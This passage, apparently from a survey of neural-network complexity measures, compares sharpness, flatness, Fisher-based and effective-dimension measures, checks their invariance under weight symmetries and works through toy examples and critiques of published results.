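$$S_{\max}(w) = \max_{\lVert \delta \odot |w|^{-1} \rVert \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The average version uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$ for weight $i$. For small $\rho$ near a minimum, the average and worst-case values are $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the trace and the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian with entries $H_{ij}|w_i||w_j|$. Multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ divides $H_{ii}$ by $c^2$ and multiplies $w_i^2$ by $c^2$, so the changes cancel. In the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$, the rescaled trace is $2b^2a^2 + 2a^2b^2 = 4$ at every solution.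 The ordinary trace was 4 at $(1,1)$ and 200.02 at $(10, 0.1)$.

The cancellation works for any symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants, including the scaling of weights in front of a normalization layer. It also works for activations other than ReLU. If an activation satisfies $\sigma(ct) = c^p\sigma(t)$ for positive $c$, multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $c^p$ leaves the network's output unchanged (*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*). For GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, the symmetry is only approximate, and so is the invariance.

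Adaptive sharpness can change under symmetries that add to weights or mix them. The softmax shift can make the weights, and therefore the steps, arbitrarily large. In attention, the problem is mixing. Suppose a head has query weights $g$ and key weights $h$, each with two entries, and the loss is $(g \cdot h - 1)^2$. The rescaled trace is $4(g_1^2h_1^2 + g_2^2h_2^2)$. Rotating $g$ and $h$ together leaves the loss unchanged but can change this trace.

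| Query weights | Key weights | $g \cdot h$ | Ordinary trace | Rescaled trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| $(0.71, 0.71)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $(10, 1)$ | $(1, -9)$ | 1 | 366 | 724 |

All three heads compute the same function. The second is the first rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves the ordinary trace unchanged but halves the adaptive trace. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that this symmetry makes half of the $4d^2$ weights redundant in a single attention layer with four $d \times d$ weight matrices.

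Adaptive sharpness still falls when a classifier that is already right becomes more confident. Tsuzuku and colleagues, who had proposed their own rescaled sharpness in 2020, suggested dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes, so that the scale of the output layer has no effect. But this discards information. With two classes, the normalized logits always differ by exactly 2, so they show only which class the model predicts, and a small perturbation matters only if it changes that prediction.

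### Measures for one layer at a time

Petzka and colleagues introduced relative flatness in 2021. If $w_s$ holds the weights into unit $s$ of a layer, and $H_{ss'}$ is the block of the Hessian for units $s$ and $s'$, it is

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle \operatorname{tr} H_{ss'}.$$

Multiplying $w_s$ by $c$ divides the corresponding blocks by the same factor, so $\kappa$ does not change. Any invertible mixing of the rows also cancels, so $\kappa$ for the query layer of an attention head does not change under the whole attention symmetry.

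da Silva and colleagues describe relative flatness as invariant to rescaling whole layers and single neurons. With this formula, the claim about neurons holds for the layer's own units but can fail for the units that feed it. Take one output unit with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, inputs $(1, 1)$ from the layer below, and squared loss with target 1. Then $\kappa = 2$. Multiplying the first input by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives the same output, but $\kappa$ rises to 51.

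Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, ignore the size of the curvature and measure only how unevenly it is spread. They divide the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of one layer's Hessian by their sum and take the negative of the Rényi entropy, a family of entropies with an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$-H_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_{i} \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\operatorname{tr} H}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

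Rényi sharpness is 0 if all the curvature lies in one direction and $-\log n$ if $n$ directions share it equally, so its range depends on the width of the layer. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, which cancels, but rescaling a single unit changes the eigenvalues' proportions. Suppose a layer has two weights into separate units, each with curvature 4 and no interaction between them. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the Rényi sharpness is $-0.69$. Doubling one weight and halving that unit's outgoing weights reduces one curvature to 1 and changes the sharpness to $-0.59$. Two layers also have the same sharpness if one's eigenvalues are all a thousand times larger than the other's.

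### Invariance and the choice of metric

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that invariance to coordinates comes automatically once we state how we measure distance. A metric is a positive-definite matrix $G(w)$ that gives a small step $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^{\mathsf T}G\delta$. Ordinary sharpness assumes $G = I$, usually without mentioning it. A change of coordinates with derivative matrix $J$ turns the metric into $J^{\mathsf T}GJ$, just as it turns the Hessian at a minimum into $J^{\mathsf T}HJ$. The product therefore changes to

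$$G^{-1}H \to J^{-1}(G^{-1}H)J,$$

which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as before.

In the one-weight model $g(x) = cx$, writing $c = u^3$ raised the curvature at the minimum from 2 to 18. A metric that equals 1 in terms of $c$ equals 9 in terms of $u$ at the minimum, so dividing the curvature by the metric gives 2 in both cases. Any metric that changes with the coordinates in this way makes the measure invariant. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that invariance is no reason to prefer one metric over another.

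They also show that failing to transform the metric can change a model's score. For one trained network, they computed the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood, a Bayesian score for comparing models that depends on the determinant of the Hessian. The score was $-212.7$. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization and repeated the calculation without transforming the metric, it was $-227.1$, although the loss term was $-143.4$ both times.

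This argument solves the problem of coordinates but not that of symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave for later work. Under the metric $G = I$, the traces at $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ still differ by a factor of fifty. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis's method, which is also claimed to be reparameterization invariant, does not remove this gap. It uses the metric $I + \nabla L\,\nabla L^{\mathsf T}$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the metric reduces to $I$ there and the traces differ by the same factor.

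To remove the gap, the metric must be invariant under rescaling. The choice $G = \operatorname{diag}(1/a^2, 1/b^2)$ is invariant in the two-weight model, and it reproduces adaptive sharpness. However, many metrics are invariant, and they can rank networks differently by simplicity. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this with diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input $x_i$ by a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With perturbations proportional to $|w|$, average adaptive sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2$, which does not change under rescaling. Scaling the perturbation of each weight by the square root of the ratio of its absolute value to its partner's gives $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ instead, which is also unchanged.

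| Products $\beta$ | $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ | $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$ | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$ | 0.64 | 1.60 |

The first sum makes the second network simpler, and the second sum makes it more complex.

Which metric best predicts accuracy depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The measure based on $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while average and worst-case versions of adaptive sharpness could rank the networks in opposite orders. If the true coefficients were all of similar size, a measure that favours evenly spread coefficients would do better.

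Flatness can also be measured in the optimizer's own metric. Kristiadi and colleagues find that minima reached by Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight, look much sharper than those reached by stochastic gradient descent when each network is measured in its own optimizer's metric. This result does not depend on the coordinates, but the two networks are measured in different metrics, so it does not show which is sharper by a common standard.

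### The Fisher metric

The Fisher information matrix has a better claim to be a common standard, because it measures a step by how much the predicted distribution changes. A length of 0.1 therefore means the same thing in any two networks that predict the same outputs from the same inputs. Jang and colleagues built a sharpness measure on it in 2022. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define a version as

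$$S_R = \operatorname{tr}(F^{-1}H)$$

and prove that it is invariant. They also cite Čencov's theorem, which singles out the Fisher metric as the only one that is invariant under sufficient statistics, meaning summaries that lose no information about the distribution.

The proof requires $F$ to be invertible, but $F$ is not invertible where there is a continuous symmetry, such as ReLU rescaling. The proof therefore does not cover the case that Ahmed and colleagues want to fix.

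When $F$ is invertible, the problem is that exact Fisher sharpness equals the parameter count for any network that reproduces the true distribution exactly. The Hessian $H$ of the expected loss then equals $F$, so $F^{-1}H$ is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of weights. Adding a constant $\gamma$ to every eigenvalue $f_i$ of $F$ before inverting makes the trace $\sum_i f_i/(f_i+\gamma)$, a softer count of directions that is one form of effective dimension.

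In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues kept only the diagonals and computed $\sum_i H_{ii}/(F_{ii}+\gamma)$. This estimate changed somewhat when they rescaled a network, which they attribute to re-estimating the Fisher matrix at the new weights. The added constant $\gamma$ is the more likely cause. Rescaling a weight by $c$ divides both $H_{ii}$ and the estimated $F_{ii}$ by $c^2$, so without $\gamma$ the ratio would stay the same apart from sampling noise.

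Their tables suggest that the constant dominates the measure. On MNIST, the Hessian trace averaged 0.8 for networks trained with batches of 32 and 143.7 with batches of 512, yet $S_R$ was about 500 times the trace in both cases. If the Fisher matrix had much effect, this ratio should vary between such different solutions. A constant near 0.002 that is much larger than the Fisher entries would produce the same ratio in both cases.

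The CIFAR-10 results are also weak evidence that $S_R$ predicts accuracy. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut $S_R$ from about 386,000 to 95,000, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also state a bound on the gap between training and test loss and interpret it as favouring flat minima, but $S_R$ is in the denominator, so the bound becomes smaller as sharpness rises.

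### Dividing out the symmetries

We can treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point instead of correcting for symmetries one at a time. The space of these points is the quotient of the weight space by the symmetry. For the two-weight model, away from $ab = 0$, the quotient has one coordinate, $c = ab$, which gives the one-weight model $g(x) = cx$. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) show that the symmetries of attention heads also give a smooth quotient at generic weight settings.

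da Silva and colleagues use this idea to define geodesic sharpness:

1. Choose a metric that the symmetry preserves.
2. Keep only the directions at right angles to the symmetry, since movement along it does not change the function.
3. Follow a geodesic, the curved-space version of a straight line, for a distance of at most $\rho$ in each of these directions.
4. Record the largest rise in the loss.

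With a suitable metric, replacing the geodesics with straight lines recovers adaptive sharpness. In the two-weight model with metric $\operatorname{diag}(1/a^2, 1/b^2)$, the steepest geodesic multiplies both weights by $e^{\rho/\sqrt2}$, while the straight line multiplies them by $1 + \rho/\sqrt2$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.023 along the geodesic and 0.021 along the straight line, but at $\rho = 1$ it rises by 9.7 and 3.7. These increases are the same at every solution.

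The quotient doesn't determine the metric. Even for the quotient model $g$, the curvature was 2 or 18 depending on whether we treated $c$ or $u$ as the natural scale. Da Silva and colleagues try two metrics and compare the choice to preconditioning, the rescaling of gradients before a training step. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient, also under a metric fixed in advance.

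The table shows which symmetries leave each measure unchanged. The attention column refers to multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix $S$ and transforming the keys so that the query-key dot products stay the same.

| Measure | Rescaling one ReLU unit | Attention symmetry | Shift of the softmax layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | yes | only if $S$ is diagonal | no |
| Relative flatness of a layer | yes for its own units, not always for its inputs | yes for the query or key layer | yes |
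| Diagonal Fisher sharpness | yes, apart from the added constant | only if $S$ is diagonal | yes |
| Geodesic sharpness and quotient flatness | yes | yes | if the shift is also divided out |
| Rényi sharpness of a layer | no, only the whole layer | only if $S$ is a rotation, reflection or uniform scaling | yes |

### Does invariance improve predictions?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not change, predicts test error. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because changing either would change the loss surface. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if sharpness and test error put the networks in the same order, $-1$ if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. If flat solutions generalize better, the correlation should be positive.

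| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-text model, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, training length, weight decay, augmentation | little on ImageNet, negative on three altered versions of it |
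| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, augmentation, sharpness-aware minimization | 0.30 or $-0.36$, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | the same | $-0.68$ without logit normalization |

Too little variation in accuracy cannot explain these failures, because test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% among the ImageNet transformers and from 45% to 95% among the BERT copies on one test of unfamiliar sentences. However, not all the ImageNet networks had reached a minimum, and away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mainly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. To rule out the effect of slope, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only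 those with at most 1% training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness and still found no consistent relationship with generalization.

The ResNets did show a strong positive correlation within groups that shared the same augmentation settings, but the correlation did not hold across groups. With logit normalization, adaptive sharpness also tracked whether the ImageNet transformers had been trained with dropout or a similar method, even though test error did not differ consistently between those trained with it and those trained without.

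da Silva and colleagues, who suspect that the attention symmetry caused the failures on transformers, report that geodesic sharpness correlates with generalization in image and text transformers more strongly than any earlier measure they know of. This supports their explanation for transformers, but it cannot explain the ResNets, which have no attention layers and whose rescaling symmetries adaptive sharpness already covers.

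Zhang and colleagues also report stronger correlations for their measure than for adaptive sharpness, using ResNets and vision transformers on small image datasets. They plot results for the value of $\alpha$ that gives the highest correlation, which favours their measure, although they also searched 13 radii for adaptive sharpness. They argue that the shape of a layer's spectrum predicts whether $\alpha$ should be above or below 1, and this prediction matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would fix $\alpha$ by that rule before looking at the accuracies. They compared each network only with others of the same architecture, varying the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay.

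### Sharpness and the learning rate

The learning rate is a particular problem because it can set the largest eigenvalue almost directly. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if that eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, typically drives the largest eigenvalue up to about $2/\eta$ and then keeps it there, a regime they named the edge of stability.

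At the edge of stability, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is near $2/\eta$, so it is about 200 for a network trained with learning rate $\eta = 0.01$ and about 20 for one trained with $\eta = 0.1$. This tenfold difference comes from the learning rate, regardless of what the networks have learned. Using the same learning rate for both does not make the comparison informative, because both eigenvalues then end up near the same number.

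Dividing out the symmetries doesn't remove the dependence on the training recipe either. For training with random batches of size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, Miyagawa proves that quotient flatness is at most $2B/\eta$ at a perfectly fitted solution that is stable in a certain average sense. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper solution. In a small test with a ten-unit ReLU network, 11 of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound. Unlike the edge of stability, the bound only limits the value and does not determine it.

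In the two-weight model, adaptive sharpness is the same at every solution, so it does not depend on the learning rate, but in real networks it does. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that both ResNets and transformers had lower adaptive sharpness when trained with larger learning rates, especially among networks with the same augmentation settings. This could explain why the correlation between adaptive sharpness and accuracy changes sign. A large learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, but it can damage the useful features of a pretrained model such as CLIP. The BERT copies fit this explanation, since they shared a learning rate and adaptive sharpness barely predicted their errors.

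Varying other settings does not necessarily give independent evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay affect the amount of noise in training, just as the learning rate does. A study that varies all four may therefore be measuring the same effect each time.

### Geometric complexity

We can avoid the weights altogether by measuring how quickly the output changes as the input changes. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network $f$ over a dataset $D$ as

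$$\mathrm{GC}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_F^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of logits and $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. A constant function scores zero. A linear function $Ax + b$ scores the sum of the squared entries of $A$, whatever the dataset. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so its score averages the values for the regions, weighted by how many data points fall in each.

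Geometric complexity stays the same under any change to the weights that preserves the logits. In the two-weight model, it equals $(ab)^2 = 1$ at every solution. A softmax shift can change it, however, because the shift changes the logits without changing the probabilities. For example, two logits $x$ and $-x$ have a geometric complexity of 2. Adding $3x$ to both gives $4x$ and $2x$, which produce the same probabilities but have a geometric complexity of 20. Subtracting the average logit for each input before differentiating would remove the effect of the shift. Doubling all the logits quadruples the geometric complexity, but it also changes the probabilities.

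Dherin and colleagues found that stronger weight penalties, larger learning rates and smaller batches all lowered geometric complexity. This dependence on the training recipe is less worrying than it is for sharpness, because two models can differ in geometric complexity only if their logit functions differ.

Miyagawa shows that, for a perfectly fitted network with one output, geometric complexity over the training set is at most a constant times quotient flatness. This follows because the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, so a small change to those weights can have the same effect as a small change to the input. The constant depends on the size of the first-layer weights and on the smallest training input, so it can differ between networks. A network with lower quotient flatness can therefore still have higher geometric complexity.

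Geometric complexity has the disadvantage of depending on the inputs. It is computed only at the data points, so a network can score low and still vary wildly between them. It also depends on the units. Rescaling pixel brightness from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the same classifier's score by 65,025. That factor cancels when two networks use the same pixel scale, but changing the units of only some inputs can reverse a ranking. For example, the function $2x_1$ scores 4 and $3x_2$ scores 9. If we record the second input as $x_2' = 2x_2$, the second function becomes $1.5x_2'$ and its score drops to 2.25.

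## Effective dimension and the amount of data

Effective dimension counts the weight directions that a given amount of data can pin down. Researchers use the name for several quantities, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. (Intrinsic dimension, the number of random directions a network needs in order to train well, is a separate idea.)

### MacKay's count

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, asked how many of a model's weights the data had really measured, using a framework credited to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. Suppose the prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision $\alpha$, the inverse of its variance. If the average loss has curvature $\mu_i$ along its $i$-th eigenvector, the total loss over $n$ examples has curvature $n\mu_i$, and the count is

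$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{n\mu_i}{n\mu_i + \alpha}.$$

Each term compares the strength of the data with the strength of the prior in one direction. It is close to 1 if the data dominate and close to 0 if the prior does. For a quadratic loss, the term is also how far the data move the weight from zero toward its best-fitting value, as a fraction of the full distance.

In regression, each weight that the data determine also fits about one unit of noise. MacKay showed that, as a result, the misfit at the most probable noise level equals $n - N_{\text{eff}}$, in units of the noise variance. The classical rule subtracts the total number of weights from $n$ instead. A companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied $N_{\text{eff}}$ to neural networks. Half of the sum that defines $N_{\text{eff}}$ also appears in estimates of the learning coefficient.

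Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived effective dimension for modern networks. They proved that in a linear model with $k$ weights and $n < k$ examples, the posterior is no narrower than the prior along $k - n$ directions, so the effective dimension cannot exceed $n$. They also trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points in the plane. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions changed none of the predicted labels. Moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially.

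### A ranking that reverses

The sample size $n$ appears in every term of the count, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has 10 curvature eigenvalues of 1, model B has 100 eigenvalues of 0.01, and $\alpha = 1$.

| Sample size $n$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 90.9 |

A has a few directions that are easy to determine, and B has many that are hard to determine. A has the higher effective dimension with fewer than 10 examples, and B does with more than 10. Whether B is more complex than A therefore depends on the number of examples $n$.

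Fixing $n$ alone is not enough, because the count depends only on the ratio $n/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the two models tie at $n = 100$ instead of 10. MacKay recommends fitting $\alpha$ to the data, which would generally give the two models different values. Using the same $\alpha$ for both does not fully solve the problem if their architectures differ. A precision of 1 on every weight allows much larger outputs in a wide network than in a narrow one, so the same $\alpha$ gives each network a different prior over functions.

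Comparing the whole curves of $N_{\text{eff}}$ against $n/\alpha$ is safer. If each of B's eigenvalues, in sorted order, is at least as large as the corresponding one of A's, then B's curve is never below A's, and the ranking holds at every sample size. If the curves cross, we should report where. The full curve also determines all the nonzero eigenvalues.

In these curves, $n$ varies in the formula while the trained solution stays fixed. Training on more data would usually lead to a different solution with different curvatures, so the curves do not predict the result of retraining.

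### The effect of rescaling on the count

MacKay's count has the same weakness as the Hessian trace, in that it can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. In the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$, the only nonzero curvature at a solution is $2(a^2 + b^2)$. With $n = \alpha = 1$, the count is $4/5 = 0.80$ at $(1,1)$ and $200.02/201.02 = 0.995$ at $(10, 0.1)$, although both settings compute $f(x) = x$.

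The gap is smaller than the fiftyfold gap in the trace because no direction can contribute more than 1. It also shrinks as data accumulate, and at $n = 100$ both counts exceed 0.997. But a large network may have thousands of directions in which the data and the prior are about equally strong, and rescaling can change all of their contributions. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so it can raise the count substantially without changing any predictions.

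A change of coordinates is less of a problem. MacKay rescales the axes so that the prior is equally strong in every direction before counting. If we record a weight in new units and convert the prior to the same units, the count does not change. The prior plays the same role as the metric in Kristiadi and colleagues' argument, and like their metric, it solves the problem of changing coordinates but not the problem of symmetry.

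The prior gives some protection if training includes a matching penalty on large weights. In the two-weight model, every nonzero minimum of the penalized loss has $a^2 = b^2$, so fully converged training could not end at $(10, 0.1)$. This guarantee does not extend to networks trained without weight decay or stopped early.

Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that the count changes under ReLU rescaling and batch normalization, and say that they compare only models with the same parameterization. This does not remove the problem, since $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ have the same parameterization. In their main experiment, which compares residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, both the count and the test loss fell as width increased, once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data. However, they computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues of each network, so no estimate could exceed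 100. If the wider networks had more eigenvalues of moderate size beyond those 100, the estimate would have excluded them.

### Counting boxes in the Fisher metric

*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) counts distinguishable models instead of determined weights. With $n$ observations, we can estimate weights to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt n$ in the Fisher metric, so we cover the space of weights with boxes of about that side length and measure how the number of boxes grows with $n$. A line needs about $\sqrt n$ boxes and a square about $n$, so the dimension is the logarithm of the number of boxes divided by $\log\sqrt n$.

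For a region $W$ of weight space with volume $V$, the formula is

$$d_n = \frac{2}{\log \kappa}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{V}\int_W \sqrt{\det\left(I + \kappa \hat F(w)\right)}\,dw\right), \qquad \hat F(w) = \frac{d\,F(w)}{\frac{1}{V}\int_W \operatorname{tr}F(w')\,dw'},$$

with $\kappa = n/2\pi$. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, use the same formula with $\kappa = \gamma n/(2\pi\log n)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. They made this change in order to prove a bound on the gap between training and test error. If the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere in $W$ and $\hat F$ has eigenvalues $f_i$, the formula reduces to

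$$d_n = \sum_i \frac{\log(1 + \kappa f_i)}{\log \kappa}.$$

The matrix $\hat F$ is the Fisher matrix rescaled so that its average trace equals the number of weights $d$. This normalization discards the model's overall sensitivity. For example, if the noise variance in a regression problem increases by a factor of 100, the Fisher matrix shrinks by the same factor, so the same number of examples determines the weights much less precisely, but $\hat F$ and $d_n$ stay the same.

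The normalization also stops the ranking of models A and B from changing with sample size. Suppose A has 10 weights and B has 100, and the eigenvalues in the example are those of their Fisher matrices. After normalization, every eigenvalue of both models is 1, so B's score is exactly ten times A's at every sample size. This formula and MacKay's count therefore rank the two models in opposite orders whenever $n$ is below 10.

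Weights that do nothing can raise the effective dimension. If we add 90 weights to A that have no effect on its output, the trace must equal 100, so the ten working eigenvalues grow from 1 to 10. At $n = 1{,}000$, with $\kappa = n/2\pi$, the effective dimension rises from 10.0 to 14.5. It returns slowly towards 10 as $n$ grows, and is still 11.9 at a million examples. MacKay's count doesn't change when we add these weights. The effective dimension's sensitivity to them is a serious defect in a measure for comparing networks of different sizes, since larger networks tend to have more weights with little or no effect.

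With small samples, the effective dimension can also exceed the number of weights. At $n = 10$, the formula gives 20.5 for the original ten-weight model A. Abbas and colleagues caution that the geometric interpretation holds only when $n$ is large enough, and that the measure need not rise steadily with $n$. As $n$ approaches infinity, the effective dimension converges to the Fisher matrix's maximum rank in the region.

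### Around one trained solution

The formula above averages over a whole region of weights, so it describes an architecture. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to a trained network by averaging over a small ball around the solution. The paper describes this local effective dimension as scale invariant, for example when a network's weights are multiplied by a constant. The normalization cancels any common factor in the Fisher matrix. In the two-weight model, this is enough to give $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ the same value when the ball is very small, because the Fisher matrix at each point has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

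The invariance fails with two such pairs of weights. The network $abx_1 + cdx_2$, with independent inputs of mean square 1 and all four weights set to 1, has a local effective dimension of 2.30 at $\kappa = 100$. Changing $(a, b)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ leaves the function the same but lowers the dimension to 1.77, because one eigenvalue now accounts for most of the trace. The same change raises MacKay's count from 1.60 to 1.80 at $n = \alpha = 1$.

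The sample size $n$ affects the effective dimension in practice as well as in toy models. For one network with about 100,000 weights trained on MNIST, Abbas and colleagues report a local effective dimension of 23,474 at $n = 500{,}000$ and 33,933 at $n = 10$ million. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so $n$ here is a setting in the formula and not the amount of data used. They also set $\gamma = 0.003$, which makes $\kappa$ about 333 times smaller than $\gamma = 1$ would. Local effective dimensions from different papers can be compared only if each paper reports $n$, $\gamma$ and the radius of the ball.

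They found that the local effective dimension fell along with the generalization error as networks grew, but they plotted it as a fraction of the number of weights. That fraction can fall while the dimension itself rises. For example, a network with 100,000 weights and a fraction of 0.3 has a dimension of 30,000, while a network with a million weights and a fraction of 0.1 has a dimension of 100,000. Their other experiment avoids this ambiguity by keeping the network size fixed and randomizing between 20% and 100% of the training labels. The dimension rose with the proportion of random labels, as a measure of complexity should.

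### A crossing between real networks

*A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (Datres, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) found a reversal like that of models A and B in small networks. It compared three fully connected classifiers on Covertype, a forest cover dataset. The first had one hidden layer and 976 weights, the second had three hidden layers and 1,007 weights, and the third had 1,005 weights but passed the data through a layer of only two units.

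The paper's effective dimension depends on the radius of the balls used to cover the weight space, and a smaller radius corresponds to more data. Of the three networks, the one with the bottleneck scored lowest, despite having more weights than the single-layer network. Of the other two, the single-layer network scored higher at larger radii and the deeper network scored higher at smaller ones. Their training losses followed the same pattern, with the single-layer network reaching a lower loss on 10,000 examples and the deeper network reaching a lower loss on 100,000.

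This is good evidence that the crossing problem does not arise only with invented eigenvalues, though it comes from one pair of networks. The full measure is a weighted average of the parameter count and an effective dimension, and the theorem that bounds the generalization error requires the parameter count to have a weight of at least two-thirds. The experiments gave the parameter count a weight of zero, so the theorem does not cover them. With the weights that the theorem requires, a comparison between networks of different sizes would depend mostly on their parameter counts.

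### Quantum and classical networks

Abbas and colleagues compared quantum neural networks with classical ones that had the same number of weights, inputs and outputs. All the networks had at most 100 weights. A quantum neural network encodes its input in the state of a set of qubits, applies a circuit whose rotation angles are the trainable weights, and reads its prediction from a measurement.

In the main comparison, each network had 40 weights, four inputs and two outputs. The researchers drew 100 random weight settings for each, with every weight between $-1$ and 1, and computed the Fisher matrices. From all the classical designs with 40 weights, they chose the one with the highest average Fisher rank. Most of this classical network's eigenvalues were still around $10^{-14}$, indistinguishable from zero, and a few were very large. The quantum network's eigenvalues were much more even.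 It had the highest effective dimension at every sample size they considered, followed by a simpler quantum model whose input encoding is easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, and then the classical network.

The curves did not cross over that range, so the choice of $n$ does not undermine this ranking. The normalization does limit what the ranking means, because all three models have the same average trace, 40, and for a fixed trace the score is highest when the eigenvalues are equal. At $\kappa = 100$, 40 eigenvalues of 1 score 40.1, while four eigenvalues of 10 and 36 zeros score 6.0. The experiment therefore measured how evenly sensitivity is spread over the weights, not the total amount.

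The effective dimension also depends on the units of the weights. In a model with two equally informative weights, recording one in units ten times smaller lowers the effective dimension at $n = 1{,}000$ from 2.00 to 1.42. A rotation angle and a classical weight have no common unit, so drawing both from the interval between $-1$ and 1 is arbitrary. The rank of the Fisher matrix does not depend on units, so the firmest part of the finding is that the quantum network's matrix had full rank and the classical network's did not.

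Abbas and colleagues also found that, after training on a simple dataset, the quantum network's Fisher-Rao norm, $w^{\mathsf T}F(w)w$, was roughly 250% higher on average. When all three models had eight weights, the quantum network reached a lower training loss than the other two on two classes of the Iris flower dataset. But these networks are very small, so the results provide little evidence about networks of the sizes people use.

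### Learning capacity

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, define a measure that does not require the weights. It comes from an analogy with physics in which the sample size plays the part of inverse temperature. Let

$$Z(n) = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}\,dw$$

be the probability that the model assigns to $n$ examples, averaged over the prior $\varphi$. The change in $-\log Z$ from one more example is approximately the average test loss $U(n)$. The learning capacity is the counterpart of heat capacity:

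$$C(n) = n^2\,\frac{d^2}{dn^2}\log Z(n) = -n^2\,\frac{dU}{dn}.$$

The learning capacity measures how fast the test loss falls as data are added. If the loss falls as $U_\infty + C/n$, it equals the constant $C$.

The relation to MacKay's count is exact for a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior centred on the optimum. Working out the integral gives

$$C(n) = \frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{n\mu_i}{n\mu_i+\alpha}\right)^2,$$

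which is half the sum of the squares of MacKay's terms. A fully determined direction contributes one half, and squaring reduces the contribution of directions that are only partly determined. At $n = 10$, where MacKay's count is the same for models A and B, A's learning capacity is 4.13 and B's is 0.41. The order reverses at about $n = 45$.

Chen and colleagues also derive, from a bound on test error, a count of the eigenvalues that are at least $\alpha/(2(n-1))$. At $n = 51$, this count jumps from 0 to 100 for B and stays at 10 for A. So even for one pair of models and one prior, B becomes more complex than A at a sample size of 10, 45 or 51, depending on the definition.

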